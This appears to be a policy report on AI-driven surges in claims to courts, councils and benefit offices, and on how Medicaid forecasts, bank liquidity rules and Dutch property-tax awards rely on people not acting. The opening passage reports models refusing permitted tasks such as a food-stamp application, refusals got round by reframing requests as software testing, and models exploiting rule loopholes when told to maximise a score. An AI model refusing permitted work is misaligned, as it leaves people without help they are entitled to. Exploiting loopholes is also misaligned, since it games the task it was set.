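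Developers can also train their models to refuse. In July 2025 some models declined to prepare what looked like a real tax return, but complied when Bock and colleagues told them they were helping to test software. Claude Cowork refused when Propel asked it to apply for food stamps on someone's behalf, but agreed when asked to help fill in the application.

Refusals were no better at stopping loopholes. Liu and colleagues found that models often refused when asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when told to get the best score under the same rules. The trained model flagged only 37% of the loopholes in its own plans as exploitative when asked to review them afterwards. Tax avoidance is also legal, so developers have little reason to turn away customers who want it. A developer's rules don't bind someone who downloads a model like Qwen and trains it at home.

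## Surges in public services that officials attribute to AI

Public offices began reporting effects of AI before agents could reliably fill in a form, because many services accept letters of any length and chatbots have been able to write convincing ones for years. Schmitz and colleagues, who searched widely for such reports, cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini concern dealings with government.

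When agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests, it counts as agentic flooding only if it substantially strains the service. An increase in people claiming what they are owed is not flooding if the office copes. Letters that double in length can flood an office even if their number stays the same.

### Eighty-four cases

Schmitz and colleagues searched 13 areas of government, such as tax, health and courts, in 12 countries. A language model with web search listed 2,288 services where flooding might be happening. Language models then gathered and reviewed evidence on nearly all of them, and a person made the final decision on each, keeping a service in the dataset only if it met three criteria.

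1. AI could plausibly make the service easier to use, for example by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
2. Official statements or another good source described a change in demand that fitted this explanation.
3. The government body itself, or a reputable outside source such as an established newspaper, had blamed AI for the change.

Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions passed, fewer than 4% of the services on the list. Officials attributed the surge to AI in 58 cases, while only outside sources did so in the other 26. Courts and legal services had the most cases (19), followed by complaints to regulators (10) and benefits (9).

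In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to write legally sophisticated text and did the rest by hand. Schmitz and colleagues counted 34 cases where requests had only become longer or more complicated, 8 where they had only become more numerous, and 42 where both had happened. Most of the people involved seemed to be acting in good faith. In Brazil, however, some tried to get disability benefits with medical certificates forged with AI, and in the United States organised campaigns submitted mass challenges to other people's voter registrations.

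Governments had responded explicitly to the surge in 56% of the cases, often just by publishing advice on how to use AI.

| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for officials | 21 | Software to analyse comments on British local development plans |
| More friction | 14 | Japan blocked some internet addresses from commenting on its energy plan |
| Small changes to the service | 13 | South Korea introduced a way to check that case numbers are genuine |

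### What the count leaves out

Schmitz and colleagues included only cases in which somebody blamed AI, so the 58 official attributions cannot show how often AI is responsible for a surge, and the 84 cases cannot show how common flooding is. They acknowledge both limits and add that they probably missed many cases in which nobody mentioned AI publicly.

The evidence for an individual case can also be thin. One official statement that AI has increased the workload could meet both the second and third criteria. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and in some of those, volume began to rise before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

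The agreement among public bodies in different countries that AI is causing the surges is weaker evidence than Schmitz and colleagues suggest. They argue that so many bodies are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, but officials everywhere have heard the same news about AI, and an overstretched office has a reason to blame AI rather than a shortage of staff.

Text may be prominent in these surges partly because officials can more easily notice AI use in it. A caseworker who reads a ten-page complaint may recognise a chatbot's style, but a tick-box form looks the same whether an agent or a person fills it in. Officials then see at most a rise in the number of forms, which could have many causes.

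### Services that pay well and are hard to use

The strain was modest in most of the 84 cases but more serious in a few, including Dutch objections to property valuations, lawsuits in German social courts, and money claims in British and South Korean civil courts. According to Schmitz and colleagues, a successful claim in these services is worth a lot to the claimant or obliges officials to do a lot of work, and the difficulty of making a claim used to be the main limit on how many people made one.

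They reason that a difficult procedure deters more requests than an easy one, so requests rise more when AI does the work. Making a procedure easier also increased requests before chatbots. When Boston introduced an app for reporting problems such as potholes, reports rose by 33%.

Governments can assess a service on both points now, without predicting how AI will develop. But the idea comes from a handful of cases that officials happened to report, and the researchers have not yet tested whether it predicts the next surge. They also name tax returns as a likely target, although growth there is limited because each person can file only one a year.

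German social courts hear disputes over pensions, unemployment benefits and health insurance. Claimants generally pay no court fee, so the main deterrent was the work of writing to the court. Some of these courts attribute most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Claimants now challenge costly refusals more often because it is easy, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants' chances of winning have improved.

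The 55% figure covers certain courts, not the whole country. It also does not separate the effect of AI from other causes of a rise, such as benefit offices refusing more claims. To separate them, researchers would need to compare the number of lawsuits with the number of refusals in the same places.

### Suing without a lawyer

The American federal courts have much better records. Anyone may sue there without a lawyer, but the plaintiff has to choose the right court, identify a law that the defendant broke and set out enough facts to keep a judge from dismissing the case. For two decades, about 11% of civil cases involved someone representing themselves. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) studies what happened next, using records of more than 4.5 million cases and leaving out prisoners and organised mass litigation.

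| | Before ChatGPT | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented cases a year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Share of civil cases | About 11% | 16.8% |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days of a self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days of a case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 |

A docket entry records a step in a case, such as a motion, a reply or an order, so the number of entries is a rough measure of the court's work. In the 54 courts with full records, entries from self-represented cases rose by 158%. There were about 87% more cases, and the average case had 38% more entries. A limit on how many cases one person may file would do little to reduce the number of entries per case.

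The growth has continued. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), Shah and Levy's later count for 2026 had reached 29,323 cases by May. If that count begins in October, when the courts' fiscal year starts, the full-year total at that pace would be between 44,000 and 50,000.

### Whether AI caused the rise

The court records suggest that AI contributed to the growth. Nearly all of it came from people who sued, whose numbers roughly doubled to 39,167, while the number of people defending themselves fell slightly. One would expect this if AI had made it easier to start a case, since people don't have to do anything to be sued.

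Shah and Levy separated the kinds of lawsuit that people had often brought without a lawyer, such as civil-rights and foreclosure cases, from those they rarely had, such as patent and product-liability cases. Self-representation rose sharply in the first group and barely in the second. All but six states exceeded their highest total of self-represented cases from any year before ChatGPT.

Shah and Levy also ran 200 complaints from each year through a commercial detector of AI text. It flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints written by lawyers, so the 18% does not measure AI use by people representing themselves. Their rate is probably higher, because the archive that supplied the complaints contains relatively few of theirs.

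Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts offers a different explanation in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Consumer debt and defaults have risen, and people in financial trouble may end up in court without a lawyer. Filings by self-represented people also rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the last major recession. Tashea mainly objects that nobody has shown these lawsuits would not exist without AI.

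The economy alone is unlikely to explain the increase, because filings took only three years to reach 79% above the old average in 2025. Debt would also explain a rise in foreclosure cases better than a rise in civil-rights cases, in which the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 28% to 36%, according to *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026).

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners as a comparison group, since few of them can use a chatbot. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more in other cases than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. The comparison accounts for changes that affect everyone in a district, such as a court becoming easier to use, but not for household debt, which affects people outside prison far more. All three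 researchers work for a company that produces tests of legal AI.

AI may have brought in new litigants without taking many clients away from lawyers. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides has held roughly steady, and Zhang and colleagues found that household spending on legal services remained above its pre-pandemic trend.

Other surges are harder to attribute to AI because companies file on people's behalf. Many complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dispute entries in credit records. Credit-repair firms, which charge people to contest such entries, were sending near-identical complaints in bulk before ChatGPT existed. A rise in total complaints does not by itself show whether consumers are using chatbots, firms are sending more letters, or firms are using AI to make their letters look individual.

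### Better-looking complaints, similar results

In the years before AI, from 1998 to 2017, self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

Results for self-represented litigants have changed little since ChatGPT's release. Among their cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed about 60% before the release and 63% afterwards. About 20% settled before and 23% afterwards, and fewer than 1% ended in a clear win in either period. These figures give little sign that easier filing has brought in many weaker cases.

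Cohen-Sasson used sentences of similar length, words that chatbots favour and a varied vocabulary to identify complaints that looked as if AI had written them, then compared these with others from the same period. Some human writing also has these features, so Cohen-Sasson used complaints from before ChatGPT to estimate how many human-written ones this test would flag. After this correction, AI appeared to have written about 14% of the complaints that plaintiffs had drafted freely instead of using a court form.

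The flagged complaints looked more professional, with 6.0 legal citations per thousand words compared with 4.4 in the others. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others, and 47.8% of the flagged cases ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0% of the others. Only 47 flagged cases ended in a clear judgment, and the plaintiff won about three of them. That is too few cases to establish whether AI changes the chance of winning.

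Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots are better at adding citations than at setting out the facts a judge needs, and that they may encourage people to pursue weak cases by agreeing with them. The test may also exaggerate the difference, because it detects people who pasted in a chatbot's text with little editing and probably leaves those who used AI more carefully unflagged.

The two studies are compatible. If about a seventh of complaints are 7.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point.

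Accounts of AI-assisted court filings vary. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen better complaints and better-informed replies, but also a persuasive brief that cited nonexistent cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer quoted by Law360 Pulse, describes a plaintiff who filed five or six very long versions of a complaint, apparently with AI. The court threw out the case, though Tyminski thinks a lawyer could have recovered something.

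### Long letters to British councils

British reports from the autumn of 2026 describe the same kind of text but contain much less data. Newport City Council in Wales said a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints was adding to the volume and complexity of its work (Thomas, 2026, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*). Rhondda Cynon Taf, also in Wales, noted more complaints about social services that AI had probably written (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*). Ceredigion County Council changed its complaints policy in response to AI-generated complaints (Wallace, 2026, *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*).

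In November, TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* described similar complaints across British public bodies, whose staff had growing workloads and no extra budget. The article uses the term "AI clog" for the problem.

Requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a public body for the information it holds, have also increased. The regulator's guidance, ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives AI as a possible reason for the rise that many authorities saw in 2025. Officials told the ICO that requests written with AI can be very long and repetitive, ask for more information, and make it harder to tell what the person wants. The correspondence that follows can also be long.

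Staff can see the length and style of submissions directly, so their reports on those are more reliable than their explanations of why the numbers have risen. Attributing a surge to AI requires comparing the numbers with earlier years and looking for other causes, which none of these reports does.

The two problems also need different remedies. The law lets an authority refuse a request if finding the information would cost too much, but the authority must first help the person narrow it. Authorities can also refuse repeated requests, coordinated campaigns and requests meant only to disrupt their work. These rules do little about an honest person whose chatbot has turned one question into three pages. In that case, the ICO suggests asking the person to check that they want everything the text asks for. It also reminds officials that a request is still valid even if AI wrote it or it cites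 rulings that do not exist.

### Access or overload

Tom Loosemore, a consultant on digital public services, argues in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* that much of the new demand is legitimate and that bad design had unfairly suppressed it. He asked an AI agent whether the council tax on a house was fair compared with its neighbours. The agent replied that the house was in a higher tax band than all of them and proposed steps towards an appeal. Loosemore estimated that an appeal would have taken one click and cost 12 pence.

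Some people who use AI to sue could not find a lawyer. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, asked about 80 lawyers and legal organisations to help him sue universities that had rejected his son, and none took the cases. Zhong used AI to write the complaints and has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them, Law360 Pulse reports. Cohen-Sasson found that 79% of complaints with signs of AI came from people who had not sued before, compared with 70% of those without.

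In *Drowning in slop* (2026), the British policy writer Sam Freedman argues that governments designed legal and regulatory procedures assuming that few of the people entitled to use them would, and that governments cannot adapt as quickly as the public has. He accepts that AI may not be the only cause of the increases.

In federal courts, self-represented people reached more than 900 settlements a quarter in 2025, up from about 390 before ChatGPT, counting only cases that ended within 180 days. More people now get something, even if the chance of success is unchanged. But judges also had to dismiss more than 2,500 of these cases a quarter, up from about 1,200, and defendants had to pay to defend themselves. Self-represented employment lawsuits rose by 49% in 2025, according to *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026).

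Most of the new litigants are not among the poorest. AI does not remove the $405 fee for filing a federal case, which courts can waive for people who cannot afford it. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42% to 36%. The number with a waiver still rose by about 30%, because the total number of self-represented plaintiffs grew.

So far the extra cases have not delayed everyone. Self-represented cases filed between 2023 and 2025 were about as likely to finish within 180 days as those filed before the pandemic. Shah and Levy warn that this may not last, because only Congress can create more federal judgeships. When demand exceeded capacity at American unemployment offices during the pandemic, the share of payments made on time fell from 90% to 52%, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues,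 2026).

Loosemore reports that benefit appeals to the DWP have risen by over 60% since 2022. A useful test would be how often the extra appeals succeed. If they succeed about as often as the old ones did, officials had been making many wrong decisions that people did not have the energy to fight. If most of them fail, they mainly lengthen the wait for people with better cases. The rise could also have causes other than AI, such as more people claiming benefits.

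Officials can use AI too, but it may not speed them up as much as it speeds up claimants. Magesh and colleagues built a system for Colorado's unemployment office that drafted follow-up questions to workers and employers, a slow part of deciding a claim. They tested it in a randomised trial on real past claims. Staff liked the system, and its questions were better than those in the old files, but staff who worked without it in the trial did just as well and as quickly.

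## Budgets and safety rules that assume people will not act

When officials estimate what a new rule will save, they have to decide how many entitled people will fail to claim. Bank regulators likewise have to decide how many depositors will leave their money alone in a crisis. The published numbers show how much friction the authorities are counting on, but they don't prove that people will behave this way.

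### The Medicaid work requirement

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 introduced a work requirement for the roughly 20 million adults aged 19 to 64 who get Medicaid through the expansions that most states have adopted. They must work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, or earn $580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. Exempt groups include parents of children aged 13 or under, pregnant women and people with serious health problems.

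States must check whether everyone who applies for Medicaid meets the work requirement or is exempt, and check again at least every six months. According to KFF's *A Closer Look at the Work Requirement Provisions* (2025), the law requires states to use payroll records and other existing data where possible. If the data don't show that a person complies or is exempt, the state sends a notice, and the person has 30 days to prove it. Anyone who loses Medicaid this way also cannot get a subsidy for private insurance.

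The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, expects the requirement to save the federal government $326 billion over ten years, more than any other Medicaid measure in the law. It also expects 5.3 million more people to be uninsured in 2034, according to AcademyHealth's *Medicaid Community Engagement (Work) Requirements* (2026). CMS, the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, published its own forecast with the detailed rules in *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026). The Urban Institute, a think tank, modelled three scenarios, summarised in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Work requirements, redetermination could mean a 55% decrease in Medicaid enrollment* (2026).

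| Forecaster | Fewer people on Medicaid | Federal saving over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | 5.7 million in 2034 | $326 billion |
| CMS | 2.3 million in 2027, then 3.1 to 3.3 million | $350 billion |
| Urban Institute, states ease the paperwork a lot | 3.0 million in 2028 | – |
| Urban Institute, states ease it somewhat | 4.9 million in 2028 | – |
| Urban Institute, states ease it little | 7.0 million in 2028 | – |

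The Urban Institute's highest figure is more than twice its lowest, although the law is the same in all three cases. The difference comes from how many people a state clears automatically and how broadly it defines poor health.

CMS forecasts a larger saving than CBO from a much smaller loss of coverage. Part of the reason is that CMS assumes the full effect from the start (Lukens, 2026, *Analysis Justifying Trump Administration’s Medicaid Work Requirement Rule Is Deeply Flawed*). Lukens works for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which opposes the work requirement. Lukens's main complaint is that CMS ignored the states that had already tried one. CMS says it did so because those programmes worked differently and are not directly comparable.

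### Arkansas in 2018

In June 2018, Arkansas became the first state to make work a condition of Medicaid. People had to report their hours every month, at first only through a website that closed overnight. Anyone who failed to comply for three months lost coverage.

About 18,000 people, nearly one in four of those subject to Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement, lost coverage within seven months, and employment did not rise. AcademyHealth reports that, according to surveys, more than 95% of the people the rule covered already complied or should have been exempt. More than 70% were not sure the rule was in force.

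The 95% describes everyone subject to the rule, though critics sometimes quote it as if it described only the people who lost coverage. Nearly 25% lost coverage, so if the survey was accurate and fewer than 5% were breaking the rule, at least about four in five of those who lost coverage were entitled to keep it.

The state's own records fit this account. Arkansas used data it already held to clear about two-thirds of the people subject to the rule. About 70% of the rest did not report. They made up 23% of everyone subject to the rule, close to the share who lost coverage.

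### Whether Arkansas is a good guide

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks forecasters have made too much of this episode. Its *CBO likely overestimates effects of Medicaid reforms* points out that opponents sued 75 days after the Arkansas rule began and that a judge stopped it within ten months. People and institutions had little time to adapt to a rule that might soon disappear.

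The article also argues that insurers will solve much of the problem. More than 70% of people on Medicaid belong to a private plan that receives a monthly payment for each member, so a plan loses money when a member loses coverage over paperwork. The Arkansas programme ended before plans could do much to prevent this.

The argument about insurers is a good one, and it suggests that they might pay for AI agents, since an insurer that could keep a member by having software collect payslips would probably buy it. But the results elsewhere resemble those in Arkansas. Lukens reports that New Hampshire and Michigan were each about to remove roughly a third of the people subject to their rules when the programmes stopped. Neither state removed them, so some might still have reported in time.

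In a more recent case, the 2025 law extended the food stamp work requirement to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents of teenagers aged 14 to 17. The number of people on food stamps fell by 14% between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than CBO had forecast, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). In Arizona it fell by about half, which officials blamed on the state's trouble implementing the new rules. The national decline also includes people who left for other reasons, such as finding better-paid work.

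Keeping the hurdle in place is also expensive. Georgia extended Medicaid to more adults on condition that they worked. The state spent $54.2 million on administration and $26.1 million on medical care in the first four and a half years, according to an official audit that AcademyHealth cites. About 16,800 people were enrolled in April 2026, although the state had expected 25,000 in the first year.

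### The first results from Nebraska

Nebraska introduced the new federal work requirement for Medicaid in May 2026, eight months before it had to. Its Medicaid director said the state could check 74% of people without asking them for anything, according to Becker's *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*.

By September at least 1,090 people had lost coverage or had an application refused, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026). Of those who lost coverage at renewal, 92% had not supplied the information the state asked for. The total may be higher, because Nebraska rejected another 4,434 applicants for unspecified reasons.

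These procedural denials don't prove that the people denied were working, since someone who wasn't working had little reason to answer the letter. But the figures do show how much the state's data matter. Of the 2,449 people who kept coverage because of their work or other activities, 97% met the income test, which a state can often confirm from payroll records. KFF notes that volunteering and self-employment don't appear in the usual databases.

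States can also let people simply declare that they comply. Of 43 states surveyed, 29 planned to accept such declarations, 9 were undecided and 5 did not want them, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026). The federal rule allows this broadly only until the end of 2027. After that, states will generally have to look for documents or data, which will make the paperwork harder.

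Many states say they need more time. In November 2026 the Trump administration told them they need not remove anyone for breaking the Medicaid work requirement until July 2027 (Landi 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*). States have until 11 December to decide, and about a dozen have said they will wait. Congressional Democrats, who take control of Congress in January and want to reverse the requirement, claimed the delay as a victory (Galewitz 2026, *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*).

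The delay reduces the first year's saving. CMS assumed that the rule would be in effect for nine months of the 2027 budget year, which ends in September. If every state waited until July, it would be in effect for three months, and by the same method enrolment would fall by about 0.8 million instead of 2.3 million.

### How much of the saving depends on paperwork

CMS published enough of its assumptions to work out how the saving would change if AI agents handled the reporting for everyone who complies.

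1. CMS assumes that 26% of the adults in the expansion group are exempt or in temporary hardship. The other 74% have to show that they meet the requirement.
2. It assumes that 12% of this 74% will not meet it and will lose coverage. That is about 9% of the whole group.
3. It assumes that 7% of everyone else will lose coverage over paperwork although they comply or are exempt. That is about 6% of the group.
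4. The total loss is therefore about 15%, and paperwork accounts for 42% of it before rounding.
5. CMS assumes that the people who lose coverage cost as much as the average member, so 42% of the $350 billion saving, about $146 billion, comes from people who are entitled to stay.

CBO's figures give a similar result. It attributes 2.8 million of its 5.7 million to the extra steps in the process, and the same share of $326 billion is $160 billion. Congress used these savings to help pay for tax cuts, so if the paperwork stopped being a hurdle, the deficit would rise by that $160 billion without a vote.

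The true figure could be smaller because the estimate relies on several assumptions, the most important being that an agent reaches everyone. In Arkansas most people were unsure whether the rule applied to them, so an agent that waits for instructions would not help them. A useful agent would have to read its user's post, recognise the notice and reply within 30 days. If only a quarter of the people who now lose out had such an agent, about $37 billion would be at risk.

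The agent would also have to fill in the form correctly. In the trial on food-stamp applications, agents guessed at missing information. A wrong guess on a Medicaid form could make the user lose coverage or amount to a false statement.

Better data matching would remove part of the saving whether or not anyone used an agent. If states halved the paperwork losses this way, $73 billion of the saving would disappear, and agents would put only the other $73 billion at risk. Data matching can confirm a salary, but an agent can put together a record of hours spent caring for a disabled relative or driving for three different apps.

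People who lose Medicaid over paperwork may also cost less than the average member. Some ignore the letter because they have insurance through a new employer. Others are too ill to deal with it and cost far more. CMS could not tell which effect was larger and made no adjustment.

The figure is larger once ordinary renewals are included. CMS started with a paperwork loss of about 14% and halved it because many people already lose Medicaid at renewal. Agents that kept up with the requirement would keep up with renewals too, which on CMS's assumptions would protect about as many people again. Those extra renewals would not reduce the law's saving, but they would make Medicaid cost more than anyone has forecast.

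Agents could also help people who would otherwise fail the requirement. CMS expects half of the group to live in states that ask for only one month of compliance between six-monthly checks. It calculates that a worker at the twenty-fifth percentile of wages earns $580 in about 27 hours. An agent with the date of the next check could advise a user with irregular shifts to take enough of them in a single month to comply. This is lawful, and CMS does not include it in its enrolment forecast. It would reduce the $204 billion that CMS expects to save on people who don't comply, as would agents that reported hours nobody had worked.

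### British forecasts and people who have never claimed

British forecasters seldom have to state the assumption that people will not claim. The DWP and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, mostly project benefit spending from the number of current claimants, adjusting for changes in population, prices and policy. That number leaves out people who have never claimed, so the forecast assumes that most of them will still not claim.

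The Winter Fuel change of 2024 made the assumption visible, because officials had to predict how many pensioners would start claiming Pension Credit. Awards rose by only a little over half as much as they had allowed for. The comparison is inexact because some claimants die or stop qualifying during the year, but friction seems to have stopped even more people from claiming than forecasters expected. CBO made the same kind of mistake with food stamps.

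Forecasts based on past claims are therefore fairly safe while people claim by hand. The risk is a change that affects many benefits at once. Policy in Practice estimates that £24.1 billion of support goes unclaimed, which is about 7% of what Britain spends on benefits and pensions. That is slightly more than the government's margin for meeting its main borrowing rule, which was expected to be £22 billion when the OBR reported in November 2025. Full take-up is unlikely, and energy, water and phone companies would bear some of the £24.1 billion because it includes their discounts for poorer customers. Even so, take-up well short of 100% would use up much of the margin.

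A gradual rise in claims caused by agents would be hard to recognise. Each new forecast starts from the latest number of claimants, so the extra claims would appear as a series of small upward revisions, which officials could easily attribute to ill health or a weak economy. To detect the agents' effect, they would have to compare the rise with a separate estimate of how many people qualify, and the government publishes its estimates of take-up more than a year late.

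### The few percent of deposits expected to leave

Bank regulators rely on depositors' inaction because banks lend out most of the money that customers deposit and cannot repay everyone at once. The liquidity coverage ratio, which the Basel Committee of central banks and regulators agreed in 2013, requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a 30-day crisis.

The rule sets the share of each kind of deposit that a bank must assume will leave. The share is 5% for "stable" household deposits, or 3% in countries with a particularly strong deposit insurance scheme. A deposit counts as stable if insurance covers it fully and the customer either has an established relationship with the bank or uses the account for everyday transactions, such as receiving a salary. The share is at least 10% for other household deposits and 40% for most uninsured deposits from ordinary companies.

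A hypothetical bank with $100 billion in deposits would need $11.5 billion in liquid assets, ignoring any money it expects to receive during the month.

| Deposits | Amount | Assumed to leave in 30 days | Liquid assets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable household | $60 billion | 5% | $3 billion |
| Other household | $25 billion | 10% | $2.5 billion |
| Uninsured company | $15 billion | 40% | $6 billion |

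If agents moved a fifth of the household money during the crisis, $17 billion would leave instead of $5.5 billion, and the bank would need twice as much in total. Deposits such as those in salary accounts are defined as stable partly because they are a nuisance to move. An agent could let the salary arrive in the same account, transfer most of the balance elsewhere that evening, and bring back enough to pay the rent on the day it is due.

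The Basel Committee partly anticipated this. In 2013 it suggested that regulators might treat deposits that customers can withdraw quickly, such as internet deposits, as less stable. Only certain accounts fit that description at the time, but nearly every account does now.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, was far faster than the rule allows for. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. They had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. Washington Mutual lost about $17 billion, or 9% of its deposits, in the ten days before it failed in 2008.

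The run on Silicon Valley Bank is weak evidence that the figure for household deposits is too low. About 94% of the bank's deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, and many belonged to start-ups whose investors knew one another and gave the same advice on the same day. The 40% loss assumed for company deposits over 30 days is the fairer comparison, and the bank was about to lose twice that share in two days.

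The bank was also exempt from the liquidity rule, because American regulators had relaxed it for banks of its type in 2019. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve calculated that under the earlier version of the rule the bank would have been about 9% short of the required assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Meeting the requirement would have forced the bank to deal with its weakness sooner, but would not have given it enough cash to pay everyone who asked.

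Phones are not the only cause of fast bank runs. Jonathan Rose (2023) points out in *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* that Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, lost about 30% of its funding in ten days in 1984. Its big depositors were professionals who could already move money by wire. AI agents could give ordinary savers the attention and speed that only such depositors used to have.

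### Agents that manage cash

Digital banking has already made deposits less stable in normal times. Koont, Santos and Zingales (2023), in *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"*, found that when American interest rates rose, deposits left banks with a digital platform faster than they left other banks, and the digital banks had to raise their deposit rates more. Many customers still did nothing. A saver with $20,000 in an account that pays 0.5% gives up $700 a year if another bank pays 4%, and an agent could move the money without being reminded.

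In an early experiment, reported in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) gave ChatGPT simulated decisions that a bank's cash manager faces, such as whether to make small payments now when a large urgent one might follow. Without special training, it kept money in reserve much as a careful manager would. The experiment did not include a bank run. But an equally cautious agent managing a company's cash would have good reason to withdraw an uninsured balance at the first credible rumour of trouble at the bank, and thousands of agents might read the same rumour within minutes.

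Insured savers get their money back if the bank fails, but they sometimes join a run anyway because they don't know this or don't trust it. An agent that took the insurance into account would have no reason to withdraw an insured balance in a panic, except to avoid a few days without access to it. Agents might therefore make household deposits less stable when interest rates change and more stable in a panic.

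Agents could also spread a large balance over several banks so that insurance covers all of it. American companies can already buy this as a service. If most depositors did it, far fewer would have a reason to run. But the insurance fund, which holds a little over 1% of the deposits it covers, would have to protect much more money.

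## What happened when governments put the effort back

Firms that file claims for thousands of people at once were removing friction long before AI agents could. When their claims strained a public office or cost a company too much, governments and companies made claiming harder or less rewarding. The results help predict how the same measures would work against agents.

### Dutch objections to property values

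Dutch municipalities estimate the value of every home each year, and several taxes depend on the estimate. Owners who think it is too high can object for free. If they hire a professional and the objection succeeds, even partly, the municipality pays a standard award towards the professional's fee.

No-cure-no-pay firms made their money from these awards. The owner paid nothing, and the firm kept the award if it won. Hearings that dealt with forty objections in two hours were common, according to a document from the Raad van State, the council that advises on Dutch legislation. In its answers to MPs, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2023), the government cited research finding that an objection took at most two hours from start to finish. It estimated that the public cost was about three times the awards, which came to €20 million in 2022. The average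 tax case took 264 days in 2020 and 487 in 2022, so people with other tax disputes waited longer too.

In 2023 the number of objections roughly doubled. The government suggested two causes, a sharp rise in house values and the firms' advertising, but could not measure either. One large firm had run a national campaign that promised an average saving of €300.

The *Wet herwaardering proceskostenvergoedingen WOZ en bpm* (Staatsblad, 2023) took effect in January 2024. It kept objections free but targeted the firms' income in three ways.

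- It cut the award to 25% of the usual amount if the owner won a change in the value, and to 10% if a court found only a procedural fault.
- It reduced the compensation for slow decisions, which had given firms a reason to drag cases out.
- It required municipalities to pay the owner instead of the firm, so that owners would notice the cases brought in their name. Firms could still ask their clients to pass the money on.

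The government also extended the cut to objections against the property tax bill, so that firms could not collect the full award by contesting the bill instead of the valuation.

The figures below come from *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026), by the Waarderingskamer, the Dutch valuation regulator. The number of other objections is the total minus the firms' objections.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
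|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in home values | 17.0% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Homes under objection | 8.0% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Objections by no-cure-no-pay firms | 305,000 | 188,000 | 154,000 | 36,000 |
| Other objections | 380,000 | 167,000 | 132,000 | 184,000 |
| Awards paid during the year | €41.0 million | €32 million | €14.5 million | – |

Most of the fall in objections in 2024 probably had little to do with the law. Property values had barely risen that year, and objections from owners who didn't use the firms, whom the law hardly affected, fell even more than the firms' did. The regulator, Waarderingskamer, noted in *Staat van de WOZ 2025* (2025) that the firms' share of objections was almost unchanged and said it was too early to judge the law.

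The evidence from 2026 is much stronger. The regulator had expected more objections because values rose by 10.6%, but the firms filed over three-quarters fewer than the year before. They had also hardly advertised. The 2026 figures date from the spring, but this matters little because the spring count for 2025 was only about 1,000 below the final one.

Although the firms cut back elsewhere, they filed about 6,900 objections for shops, offices and other business premises in 2026, compared with 6,700 by the spring of 2025. A business may have enough tax at stake to pay a firm itself, which would make a smaller award matter less.

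### The court challenge

In July 2024, during the law's first year, the Dutch Supreme Court set aside an older rule that set a lower rate of payment for objections of this kind. That made the new law less effective, so parliament cut the 25% to 12.5% from 2025, according to Schep's *Het was een fijn gesprek, maar uw bezwaar is helaas te laat* (2025).

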